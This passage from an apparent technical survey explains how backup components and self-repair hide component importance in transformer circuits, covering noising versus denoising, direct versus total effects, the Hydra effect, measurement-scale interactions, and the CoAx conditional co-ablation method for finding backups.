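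They then ranked all the attention heads by noising and by denoising on five tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
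| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

A corruption that makes the rankings agree more is not necessarily better. Swapping the two names, the milder corruption, increases agreement partly by hiding the heads that detect repetition. The noising ranking would then leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, the size of the known circuit. With three unrelated names, one of those heads, head 5.5, ranks second.

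Benchmarks can also hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models made with Tracr, which compiles a program into transformer weights, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found practically no interaction at any component in 99 of them. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the components' effects usually just add. Doing well on these models therefore doesn't show that a method can handle redundancy.

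In GPT-2 small, the interaction is often larger than the effect that noising reports. These averages come from 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a three-name version, and the ranks are out of 144 heads:

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
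| 10.0 | name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda expected noising to reveal a masked component, because backups usually make up for only part of its loss. Head 9.9 retains about 11% of its pure effect under noising, but noising head 9.6 *improves* the answer. A researcher who relied on noising would therefore class head 9.6, the second-strongest name mover, among the most harmful heads in the model.

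Denoising has the opposite weakness. The three-name sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring a head that steers attention towards "Mary" has little effect. Restoring a name mover works because its output already contains the name. Running both directions covers more cases than either alone, but requires one extra patched run per component. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the pure effect varied between sentences by more than its average size, so a ranking based on a handful of prompts would be unreliable.

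A negative interaction means that the head contributes less when its bypass is clean. A backup could cause this, but so could counterweights or normalisation. A backup can also have an interaction near zero. For example, backup head 11.2 has an interaction of just +0.002, yet it switches from opposing the right answer to supporting it once the name movers are gone.

### Two interactions with opposite signs

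This interaction is easy to confuse with the interaction between two removed components. For a network with only A and B, the interaction between removed components is

[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)] − [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]
= Y(0, 1) + Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

These are the same four outputs with every sign reversed, the same flip as between adding components and removing them.

| | Single-component interaction | Interaction between two removed components |
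|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (either-or, both active) | −1 | +1 |
| Partners (both needed) | +1 | −1 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both quantities, so a reader who interprets the sign the same way in each will mistake substitutes for partners. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 behave like partners. Their single-component interactions are +1.236 and +1.062, but their interaction when both are removed is −0.503.

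Reversing the sign does not reliably convert one quantity into the other in a real model, because the single-component value combines a head's relations with everything in its bypass. For example, the negative name mover 10.7 has a positive single-component interaction (+0.365), and its pair interaction with 8.6 is also positive (+0.630). Head 10.7 does much less harm once 8.6 is gone, so 8.6 is neither a substitute for it nor an ordinary partner.

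## Testing whether importance is being masked

Searching a network for hidden backups can take thousands of runs, so it makes sense to check for masking first with two quick comparisons. The first compares what a component contributes by itself with what the network loses without it. The second compares the damage from removing several components together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

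### Direct effect against total effect

Let Y be the output of the intact network, for example the logit of the right answer. For a component c,

total effect T = Y − (output with c removed and all later components recomputed),

direct effect D = Y − (output with c removed and all other components held at their intact values).

An ordinary knockout measures T. A transformer's direct effects need no knockout, because each component simply adds its output to the residual stream. For zero ablation,

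D = (o · w) / σ,

where o is the component's output at the last position, w is the direction in the stream that raises the logit, and σ is the normalisation scale in the intact run. One intact run therefore gives D for every component.

The difference D − T is the amount that later components and normalisation restore. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures such gaps in several model families and gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. The other 0.3 must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a later head whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

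If the total effect T is larger than the direct effect D, much of the component's effect passes through other components, as when the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. A large D with a small T suggests that other components are compensating. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured a direct effect of 2.52 and a total effect of 0.28.

The comparison also works for components that are damaged but still running. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54 logits.

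### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison across a whole model, a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They measured the logit of the model's own top prediction minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

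They removed one whole attention layer or MLP layer at a time by resampling, averaging over 15 replacements. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two effects were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer again after each removal. In one example, they removed attention layer 18 and attention layer 20 began to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Adding up the changes gives a measure of the whole response:

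compensation = Σ (direct effect after the removal − direct effect before it), summed over all later layers.

At the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It tended to be larger on prompts where the removed layer had contributed more. This relationship was strongest at attention layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

Some of this compensation came from MLP layers rather than from other attention layers taking over. In the intact model, late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the top prediction, a role McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. They lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that prediction was removed. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with depth, and at layer 23 they supplied almost all of it. The 92% figure therefore mostly reflects weaker erasure, with little contribution from backups.

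A toy model in the same paper shows why the gap between D and T cannot distinguish erasure from self-repair. A component writes x to the output, a later one adds f, and x normally equals u. With erasure, f = −x, so the output is always 0. With self-repair, f is 0 when x is present and u when x is removed, so the output is always u. In both cases, D is u and T is 0.

The study also weakened Wang and colleagues' guess that backups come from dropout, because the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggested instead that training might occasionally break components by accident and so favour networks that still work without them, though they had no direct evidence for this.

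### Joint removal against the sum of single removals

For a set of components S, let e(S) be the effect of removing them all and e(i) the effect of removing component i alone. The quantity to check is

excess = e(S) − Σ e(i).

For two components, this excess is the interaction defined earlier. For a larger set, it is the sum of the interactions of every pair, triple and larger group within the set. A positive excess suggests masking.

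The MLP layers in Wang and colleagues' IOI experiments look like a case of this. Removing the first layer alone made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the other eleven did little harm, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference by about 4.7. If their effects were additive, the single losses would average 0.42, or 12% of the intact logit difference. Losses that large would be hard to call negligible, so the joint loss probably exceeds the sum of the single losses, but confirming this would require adding up all eleven.

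The choice of set matters a great deal. Gong and colleagues compared joint and single removals for the name movers and their backups, again on the logit difference:

| Removed set | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| all 11 heads | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

The joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses only when the set contains components from both groups. For a random set of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum. A researcher who doesn't know the groups in advance might try all the components of one type, or those with the highest gradient scores.

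*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also found that removing a whole community of attention heads did far more damage than removing its parts separately, and it calls this "the signature of redundancy". But large disturbances can compound even when they have nothing to do with what the components compute.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in an image classifier built from attention blocks and Mamba blocks (another way of combining information across an image). Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest version lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, 7.0 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. As a control, they shuffled the numbers in the change that each removal makes to the residual stream, which preserved the size of the disturbance but scrambled its content. When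 they used the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks, so that their disturbances still lined up, the joint loss was 2.5 times the sum of the single losses.

The real excess was therefore much larger than the control's. The result was weaker for pairs of blocks, where only one of the four most strongly interacting pairs had a significantly larger excess than its shuffled control. A modest excess measured without such a control is poor evidence of redundancy.

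Removing components together can also cause a smaller loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that runs some layers a second time. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together caused only 15–33% of the summed single losses, compared with 96–103% for layers spaced apart. This pattern would be expected if neighbouring second passes depend on each other.

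Some papers call this pattern redundancy, the opposite of how the word is used here. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to two heads with a joint loss of 0.73 and single losses that sum to 2.24. At least one of the single losses must be 1.12 or more, so removing the other head as well undid some of the damage. The two heads may produce similar outputs, but neither could fully replace the other.

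### How the measurement scale creates interactions

Whether knocking out A and B together has more than the sum of their separate effects depends on how the effects are measured. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and A and B each add 3 to the logit difference in favour of the correct one. The intact model's logit difference is 5 on an easy prompt and 1 on a hard prompt. A logit difference of d gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

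| Prompt | Measure | Intact | A or B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Logit difference | 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Easy | Probability of right answer | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.27 | +0.50 |
| Easy | Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Hard | Logit difference | 1 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Hard | Probability of right answer | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| Hard | Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

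The components do the same thing in every row and never interact on the logit scale. But when measured by accuracy, either component appears to be enough on the easy prompt, while both appear to be needed on the hard one. On the easy prompt, the probability starts near its ceiling of 1, so the first removal barely lowers it. On the hard prompt, the first removal brings the probability close to its floor of 0, so the second can lower it only slightly further.

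Geneticists have the same difficulty with traits. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Sailer and Harms, 2017) re-examined seven datasets with reported interactions among several mutations. Five had non-linear scales, which can produce spurious interactions, but significant interactions remained in all seven after correcting for this. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for probabilities, their logarithms and log-odds. When there are only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit difference.

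Logits are usually the best choice for a transformer, because components' contributions add up on that scale until normalisation, but they do not settle every case. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that some interactions survive any rescaling that preserves order, such as when a factor raises the outcome in one condition and lowers it in another. The name movers' interaction is not of this kind, because removing them lowers the logit difference in both conditions, by 0.28 with the backups present and by 1.00 without them. A scale that compressed low logit differences could make the two losses equal. Better evidence comes from inside the network, where the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled after the name movers were removed, a change that rescaling the output cannot explain.

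### What each test misses

Small networks show which arrangements each test can detect. In the second and last rows, A and B affect the output only through a later component.

| Arrangement | A's direct effect | A's total effect | Joint loss minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 3 to a logit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B both active, and the later component needs only one | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B dormant until A is removed | 1 | 0 | +1 |
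| A adds 2 and B cancels half of it | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| The later component needs both A and B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Comparing direct and total effects misses compensation that is already active in the intact network. In the second row, B already supplies the signal, so nothing has to change when A is removed. Removing a set that includes both A and B does reveal the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues saw something similar in models where two neurons carried much of a true-or-false judgement. Slightly weakening both neurons changed later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. They attribute this to the untouched neuron still carrying part of the signal when only one is weakened.

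Neither test can distinguish a dormant backup from a counterweight. Normalisation can also make D and T differ, even for a head in the last layer.

The opposite error is also possible, because a removal can make some later components compensate and others perform worse. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.89 logits, and the output fell by 0.48. The gap of 0.41 is much smaller than the actual compensation. When they kept selected backup and suppressing heads from responding, the output fell by 1.77, so those responses had been preventing 1.29 logits of further damage. Joint removals can also hide interactions, since a set containing one pair of substitutes and one pair of partners can have an excess of exactly 0 when the two interactions cancel.

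The direct-effect test works especially poorly for early components, because they often contribute little directly to the final logits. In McGrath and colleagues' results, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. If an early component has a substitute, its total effect can also be small, and it will then look irrelevant on both measures.

One remedy is to measure a component's direct effect on a later component instead of on the output. Wang and colleagues' *path patching* does this by changing what one head sends to a chosen receiver while holding the other heads fixed. But it recomputes the MLP layers in between, so its "direct effect" already includes any compensation from them. Comparing this direct effect with a total effect would miss the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found.

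## Finding the backups of a known component

A gap between a component's direct and total effects suggests that something else is compensating, but does not identify what. The search is easiest when the researcher already knows which components normally produce the behaviour, called the primary set. The researcher measures the effect of every other component with the primary set in place, then removes the primary set and repeats the measurements. Components whose effects have grown are candidate backups.

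### The manual search

Wang and colleagues did an early version of this by hand, using path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits before and after knocking out the name movers. Some of the heads with large direct effects after the knockout were S-inhibition heads, which already had a role in the circuit. Wang and colleagues kept the eight others that changed the logit difference by more than 2%.

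This procedure finds only heads that act directly on the logits, and it requires a right and a wrong answer to compare. It also selects heads that are strong after the knockout even if they were just as strong before.

*ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) later repeated the knockouts with whole groups of heads, and both reproduced the backup effect using averages taken within each sentence template. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, however, the top-ranked interaction was between the name movers and the negative name movers, not between the name movers and their backups.

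### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the search into an automatic method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. It measures the change in all the logits, so the researcher does not need to know the right answer. To turn this long list of changes into one number, they use

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over the prompts.

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the logit changes. With this weighting, called Fisher weighting, changes to very unlikely tokens barely affect E, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect it at all, because the model's predictions stay the same. If two tokens each have probability 1/2, raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives E = 1, while raising both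 by 1 gives E = 0.

The CoAx score of a candidate u, given a primary set S, is

growth = E(effect of removing u once S is gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model).

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on the prompts and store its logits and probabilities.
2. Remove each candidate alone, and compute E for the change from step 1.
3. Remove the whole primary set at once and store the new logits.
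4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate in turn, and compute E for the change from step 3, using the probabilities from step 1.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4, and rank the candidates.

With N candidates, this search takes 2N + 2 runs through the prompts and no gradients. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so it needs 284 runs. These took about six seconds with 48 prompts on one graphics processor. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the search took six minutes.

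The next table shows the score for different components. Each effect is a single number, negative if the component opposes the behaviour, so E is the effect squared.

| Component | Effect with S present | Effect with S removed | E with S removed | Growth | Ratio of the two E values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.75 | 16 |
| Equally important throughout | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
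| Strong, and slightly stronger afterwards | 3 | 3.6 | 12.96 | 3.96 | 1.44 |
| Counterweight with nothing left to oppose | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Opposes at first, then supports | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The backup's squared effect rises by 2² − 0.5² = 3.75. The component with an effect of 2 in both measurements gains nothing, although a ranking based only on the second measurement would rank it equal to the backup. The subtraction also moves a simple counterweight to the bottom of the list.

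The last three columns show two weaknesses in the score. Because it squares the effects, a component that was already strong can outrank a true backup after a modest proportional increase. Dividing the two E values instead of subtracting them avoids this, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero. Neither the difference nor the ratio detects a component that switches from opposing the behaviour to supporting it equally strongly.

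### Why single scores from the intact network fail

Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement is sometimes indispensable. Their proof uses the formula for a dormant backup given earlier. Let

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w,

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, b is the backup's activation, and w is a list of logit changes that are not all equal. A second candidate, n, does not appear in the formula at all. In the intact network, q, b and n are all 1.

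The two candidates then look identical in three ways:

- Both have an activation of 1.
- Removing either one has no effect, because the bracket stays at 1.
- The output's derivative with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is 0 when q is 1. Its derivative with respect to n is also 0.

Any score calculated from these three measurements is the same for b and n. Once the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b, so removing the backup changes the logits by w, while removing n still changes nothing. E(w) is greater than 0 because the entries of w differ and a transformer gives every token a nonzero probability. CoAx therefore scores the backup at E(w) and the irrelevant component at 0.

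The proof covers scores that describe one component at a time, so it does not rule out finding backups in the intact network by measuring how components relate to each other. In the same formula, the mixed second derivative is −w for q and b but 0 for q and n, so it separates the two candidates without any knockout.

Relational measurements also do well on the real circuit. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the sizes of their outputs varied with those of the name movers. This ranking placed a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name from the end of the sentence did so 96% of the time. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to measure how closely what two of the name movers write aligns with what ten later heads use to direct their attention. This alignment had a rank correlation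 of 0.82 with how strongly each later head responded to changes in the name movers. Such measurements can produce a good shortlist of possible backups, but a head may resemble a name mover without replacing it when the name mover is removed.

### Interactions of every order

A candidate may interact with one primary component, or only with several at once. Removing the whole primary set captures both cases. In the notation introduced earlier, e(S) is the effect of removing a set S, and I(T) is the part of an effect that belongs to the group T as a whole. The effect of any set is the sum of I over all the groups inside it. A candidate's conditional effect is therefore

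e(S with u) − e(S) = Σ I(R with u), summed over all subsets R of S.

The subtraction cancels every group that does not contain u. The term where R is empty is u's ordinary knockout effect. Removing it leaves the change in u's effect, which is the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of the primary set.

With three name movers, this sum has seven terms for each candidate: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Measuring the terms separately would mean removing the candidate together with every subset of the name movers, which takes eight runs per candidate instead of two.

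Testing the larger groups matters in the earlier network where any one of three components is enough. C's effect rises from 0 to 1 only when A and B are both removed, so removing just one of them at a time would miss it.

On the IOI circuit, the larger groups made little difference. A version of CoAx that added up only the pair interactions had an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full version, but needed twice as many runs. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. CoAx measures only the total, so a positive and a negative interaction can cancel and leave no growth.

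### How well it recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and checked how high the eight documented backups came in each ranking of the 141 remaining heads.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best single-component score from the intact model (a gradient method) | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
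| CoAx growth | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the logit difference | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two E values | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, which still achieves 0.905 without the Fisher weighting. The method also needs little data, achieving 0.931 with 16 prompts and 0.941 with all 96. All eight backups are in late layers, but CoAx still achieves 0.909 when the candidates are restricted to those layers, so it isn't simply favouring late layers.

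The AUC of 0.941 overstates how useful the ranking is in practice. Only four of the top eight heads, and six of the top 20, are backups that Wang and colleagues documented. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, is 0.557, far above the roughly 0.06 expected from a random ranking.

Some of those four may be backups that the original list missed, since its cut-off was arbitrary. But the squaring may also have led CoAx to select heads that were already important. With all the name movers intact, removing one of the CoAx top eight lowered the logit difference by 0.112 on average, compared with 0.046 for a documented backup. After the name movers were removed, the averages were 0.136 and 0.102, so the effect grew more than twice as much for the documented backups as for the heads CoAx selected.

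The change in direct effect outperforms CoAx partly because it resembles the method that produced the labels. It needs the right and wrong names, and its top eight heads repeatedly include 10.7, a negative name mover. CoAx doesn't need the names because it scores the whole output. For every documented backup, less than 1% of the effect that CoAx measures lies in the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one. Gong and colleagues take this as a reason to score the whole output, since a narrower score would ignore most of what the heads do. But it also means that CoAx ranks these heads almost entirely on effects other than the choice between the two names.

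The researchers built a second reference list from the intact model alone, to avoid relying on labels that came from a knockout. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names, then separated strong contributors from weak ones. The strong ones were the three name movers. The five weak ones were three documented backups plus heads 11.1 and 11.6. CoAx recovered these five with an AUC of 0.983, while single knockouts scored 0.444. Five heads is a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that CoAx's success is due only to the original labels.

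### Choosing the primary set

CoAx works only if the researcher supplies the right primary set. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When these sets replaced the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40, so the documented backups ranked slightly lower than other heads. The growth therefore comes from removing the name movers specifically, not from any disturbance of the same size.

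Other parts of the same circuit did not work as substitutes. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.69, and removing the induction heads gave 0.36.

Small mistakes in choosing the primary set do less harm. With only one of the three name movers in the set, the AUC was still 0.94, and with two it was 0.97. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who is unsure about a head is therefore usually better off leaving it out.

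Normalisation could inflate every remaining head's effect after a removal. Holding the normalisation scale at its intact values raised the AUC to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the other heads' average growth fell below zero, so normalisation had been adding noise to the ranking rather than creating the signal.

### Do the selected heads do the work of backups?

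A high rank shows that a head's effect grew, but not that the head restores the behaviour. Gong and colleagues ran three more tests on the top eight heads from each ranking.

The *freezing* test removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. If the heads normally compensate, the logit difference should fall further than it does when they are free to respond.

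The *completion* test began with the known circuit without its backups. Removing the name movers lowers the full model's logit difference, and removing them from an accurate circuit should lower its logit difference by the same amount. The gap between the two drops is the circuit's incompleteness, measured here only for this removal. The researchers added the selected heads to the circuit to see whether the gap narrowed.

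The *knockout* test removed the name movers and the selected heads together, then measured the distance between the logit difference on each prompt and its value after removing the name movers and the documented backups.

| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Extra loss when frozen | Incompleteness once added | Distance from documented knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' labels | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
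| CoAx growth | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of the two E values | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Effect with the name movers removed | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Outputs that vary with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The counts are averages over four sets of prompts. With no heads added, incompleteness is 0.47.

Freezing the CoAx heads causes a loss of 0.90 logits, more than freezing the documented backups does, which is good evidence that the CoAx heads contribute to the recovery. But freezing the heads whose outputs vary with those of the name movers causes a loss of 1.97 logits, even though only three of these heads are documented backups and the set does badly on the other two tests. A large loss therefore shows that the model relies on the frozen heads after the knockout, but it doesn't show that they are the missing group of backups.

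Completion has a similar problem, because heads with large effects of any kind can push the circuit's response towards the right total. CoAx roughly halves the incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24, and does better than the documented backups. But the lowest value, 0.18, comes from a set with only one documented backup.

The knockout test is the weakest evidence for CoAx. Random heads have a distance of 1.24, which is not far above CoAx's 0.99 and lower than every other method's in the table except the ratio's. Removing the documented backups after the name movers lowers the average logit difference from 2.29 to 1.27, so removing no further heads would leave an average distance of at least 1.02, which makes CoAx's 0.99 look weaker still.

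CoAx does better when the comparison covers the model's whole output. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.17 between the CoAx knockout and the documented one, compared with 0.47 when random heads were knocked out instead. The CoAx knockout also disturbed predictions on unrelated text less than the random knockouts did (0.14 against 0.24).

The researchers also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter instead of removing them. The average effect of removing a documented backup rose by 0.014 or 0.015 at each step. This steady rise is more consistent with the proportional response that Ahmad and colleagues describe than with a sudden switch.

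### Other behaviours and other models

No other circuit has a comparable list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues measured compensation directly. After removing a primary set, they froze one remaining head at a time and recorded how much further the behaviour declined. They then compared this measure of repair with CoAx growth on separate prompts, using four primary sets and three prompt forms for each.

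The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was highest for the name movers (0.204) and almost zero for the duplicate token heads (0.030). The correlation may be low partly because most heads repair nothing, so their order is mostly noise. Even so, a head's position in the full ranking poorly predicts how much repair it does.

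The other transfer test covered eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The task was to predict the next token in a repeated random sequence. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, and CoAx chose ten more heads to remove with them. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in the smallest Pythia model to 22 times in Qwen2.5 7B.

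But random heads are an easy comparison. Knocking out the ten heads with the largest single-knockout effects did more damage than knocking out CoAx's selection in three of the eight models, and almost exactly the same damage in a fourth. Knocking out each model's next-strongest induction heads also did more damage than CoAx's selection in three models. Any set of important heads can do well on this test, including heads that were already important before the primary set was knocked out. The test shows that CoAx finds heads that matter to the task in other models, but not that they are backups.

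### Not every labelled backup gains importance

All these tests use the eight documented backups as a reference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked whether each of them becomes more important when the name movers are replaced. They measured the effect of replacing each head's output with its value on a three-name sentence, once with the name movers intact and once after replacing all three in the same way. The increase in a head's effect is the interaction between that head and the whole group of name movers.

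| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | favours the wrong name | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| 11.9 | copies both names | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | lowers the logit of the second "John" | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
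| 10.1 | like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |

Three of the four heads that behave most like name movers (10.1, 9.0 and 10.10) hardly change. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about 80% of the total growth, although neither behaves like a name mover in the intact model. Resemblance to the primary set therefore poorly predicts which heads will compensate.

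Squaring can also hide cases like head 11.2. The size of its effect on the logit difference falls from 0.359 to 0.237 after the knockout, so a squared score based on that measure would fall too. CoAx scores the whole output and may treat the head differently, but researchers using any squared score should also record the direction of each effect.

These figures also show why the primary set should be replaced as a group. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced only 9.9, the strongest name mover, the eight heads grew by a total of about 0.32, with head 11.2 gaining just 0.008. When they replaced the whole group, the total was 1.06.

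The three unresponsive heads may still be backups. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effects, whereas these figures are total effects. If one backup is removed after the name movers, the other seven may compensate for it, as they did for the name movers. The figures from Gong and colleagues suggest that this happens to some extent. With the name movers gone, the losses from removing each of the eight backups individually add up to about 0.82, but removing all eight together causes a loss of 1.02.

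Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a backup in a circuit where none had been reported. The task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work had described GPT-2 small's first few MLP layers, numbered from 0, as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. If one layer relies on another, removing the earlier one should make the later one less important. Removing MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum that might be expected for two layers with no such link. MLP 2's effect therefore grew from 0.517 to 0.733 when MLP 1 was missing. MLP 2 also became more important when MLP 3 was missing, while the other four pairs showed the decrease expected in a chain.

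### Backups of backups

Any search that removes one candidate at a time can miss backups that cover for each other. Suppose A normally produces the output, B takes over if A fails, and C takes over if both fail. With A as the primary set and already removed, removing B has no effect because C takes over, and removing C has no effect because B is working. Both candidates have a growth of 0, so a conditional search finds neither.

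| Already removed | B's total effect | B's direct effect | C's total effect | C's direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Measuring direct effects solves this problem. Once A is gone, B supplies the output, and its direct effect rises from 0 to 1. The researcher can then add B to the primary set, measure again and find C. Wang and colleagues' manual method therefore works better than CoAx when several backups cover for each other, as long as they act on the output directly. Real backups usually compensate only partly, so CoAx can detect some growth, but running both measurements takes little compute.

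Repeating the search also takes little compute. The researcher adds the newly found backups to the primary set, removes the larger set and measures the remaining candidates again. Gong and colleagues point out that the effects measured in the intact network can be reused, so each new round takes about one run per candidate instead of two. For finding components that compensate specifically for the loss of the new backups, a better baseline is the previous round, in which only the original primary set was missing, and those measurements can be reused too.

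A second round of searching could find more backups in the IOI circuit, since about half of the original logit difference remains after all three name movers and all eight documented backups are removed. But errors can accumulate across rounds. Up to four of CoAx's top eight heads might be wrong if all eight were added to the primary set, and four unrelated heads were enough to lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.74. It would be safer to add only the few heads whose contributions clearly grow and that pass a freezing test.

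At some point the remaining components stop supporting the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all the heads outside the known 26-head circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact. After the circuit had been removed, removing the same heads raised it by 1.08, because they were now pushing the output towards the wrong name. A repeated search should therefore track the direction of the effects and stop when removing the remaining candidates together no longer harms the behaviour. Stopping when no single candidate has an effect would be too early, because each of the last two backups may still compensate for the loss of the other.

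## Searching without knowing which component is backed up

A conditional search starts by removing a known set of primary components. But if a component's backups fully compensate for its removal, the researcher has no reason to include it in that set. The alternative is a blind search for groups of components that mask each other's effects.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. The times below assume the speeds of Gong and colleagues' conditional search, about 47 knockouts a second on GPT-2 small and 6 a second on Llama 3.1 8B.

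| Model | Heads | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 (4 minutes) | 487,344 (3 hours) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 523,776 (1 day) | 178,433,024 (1 year) |

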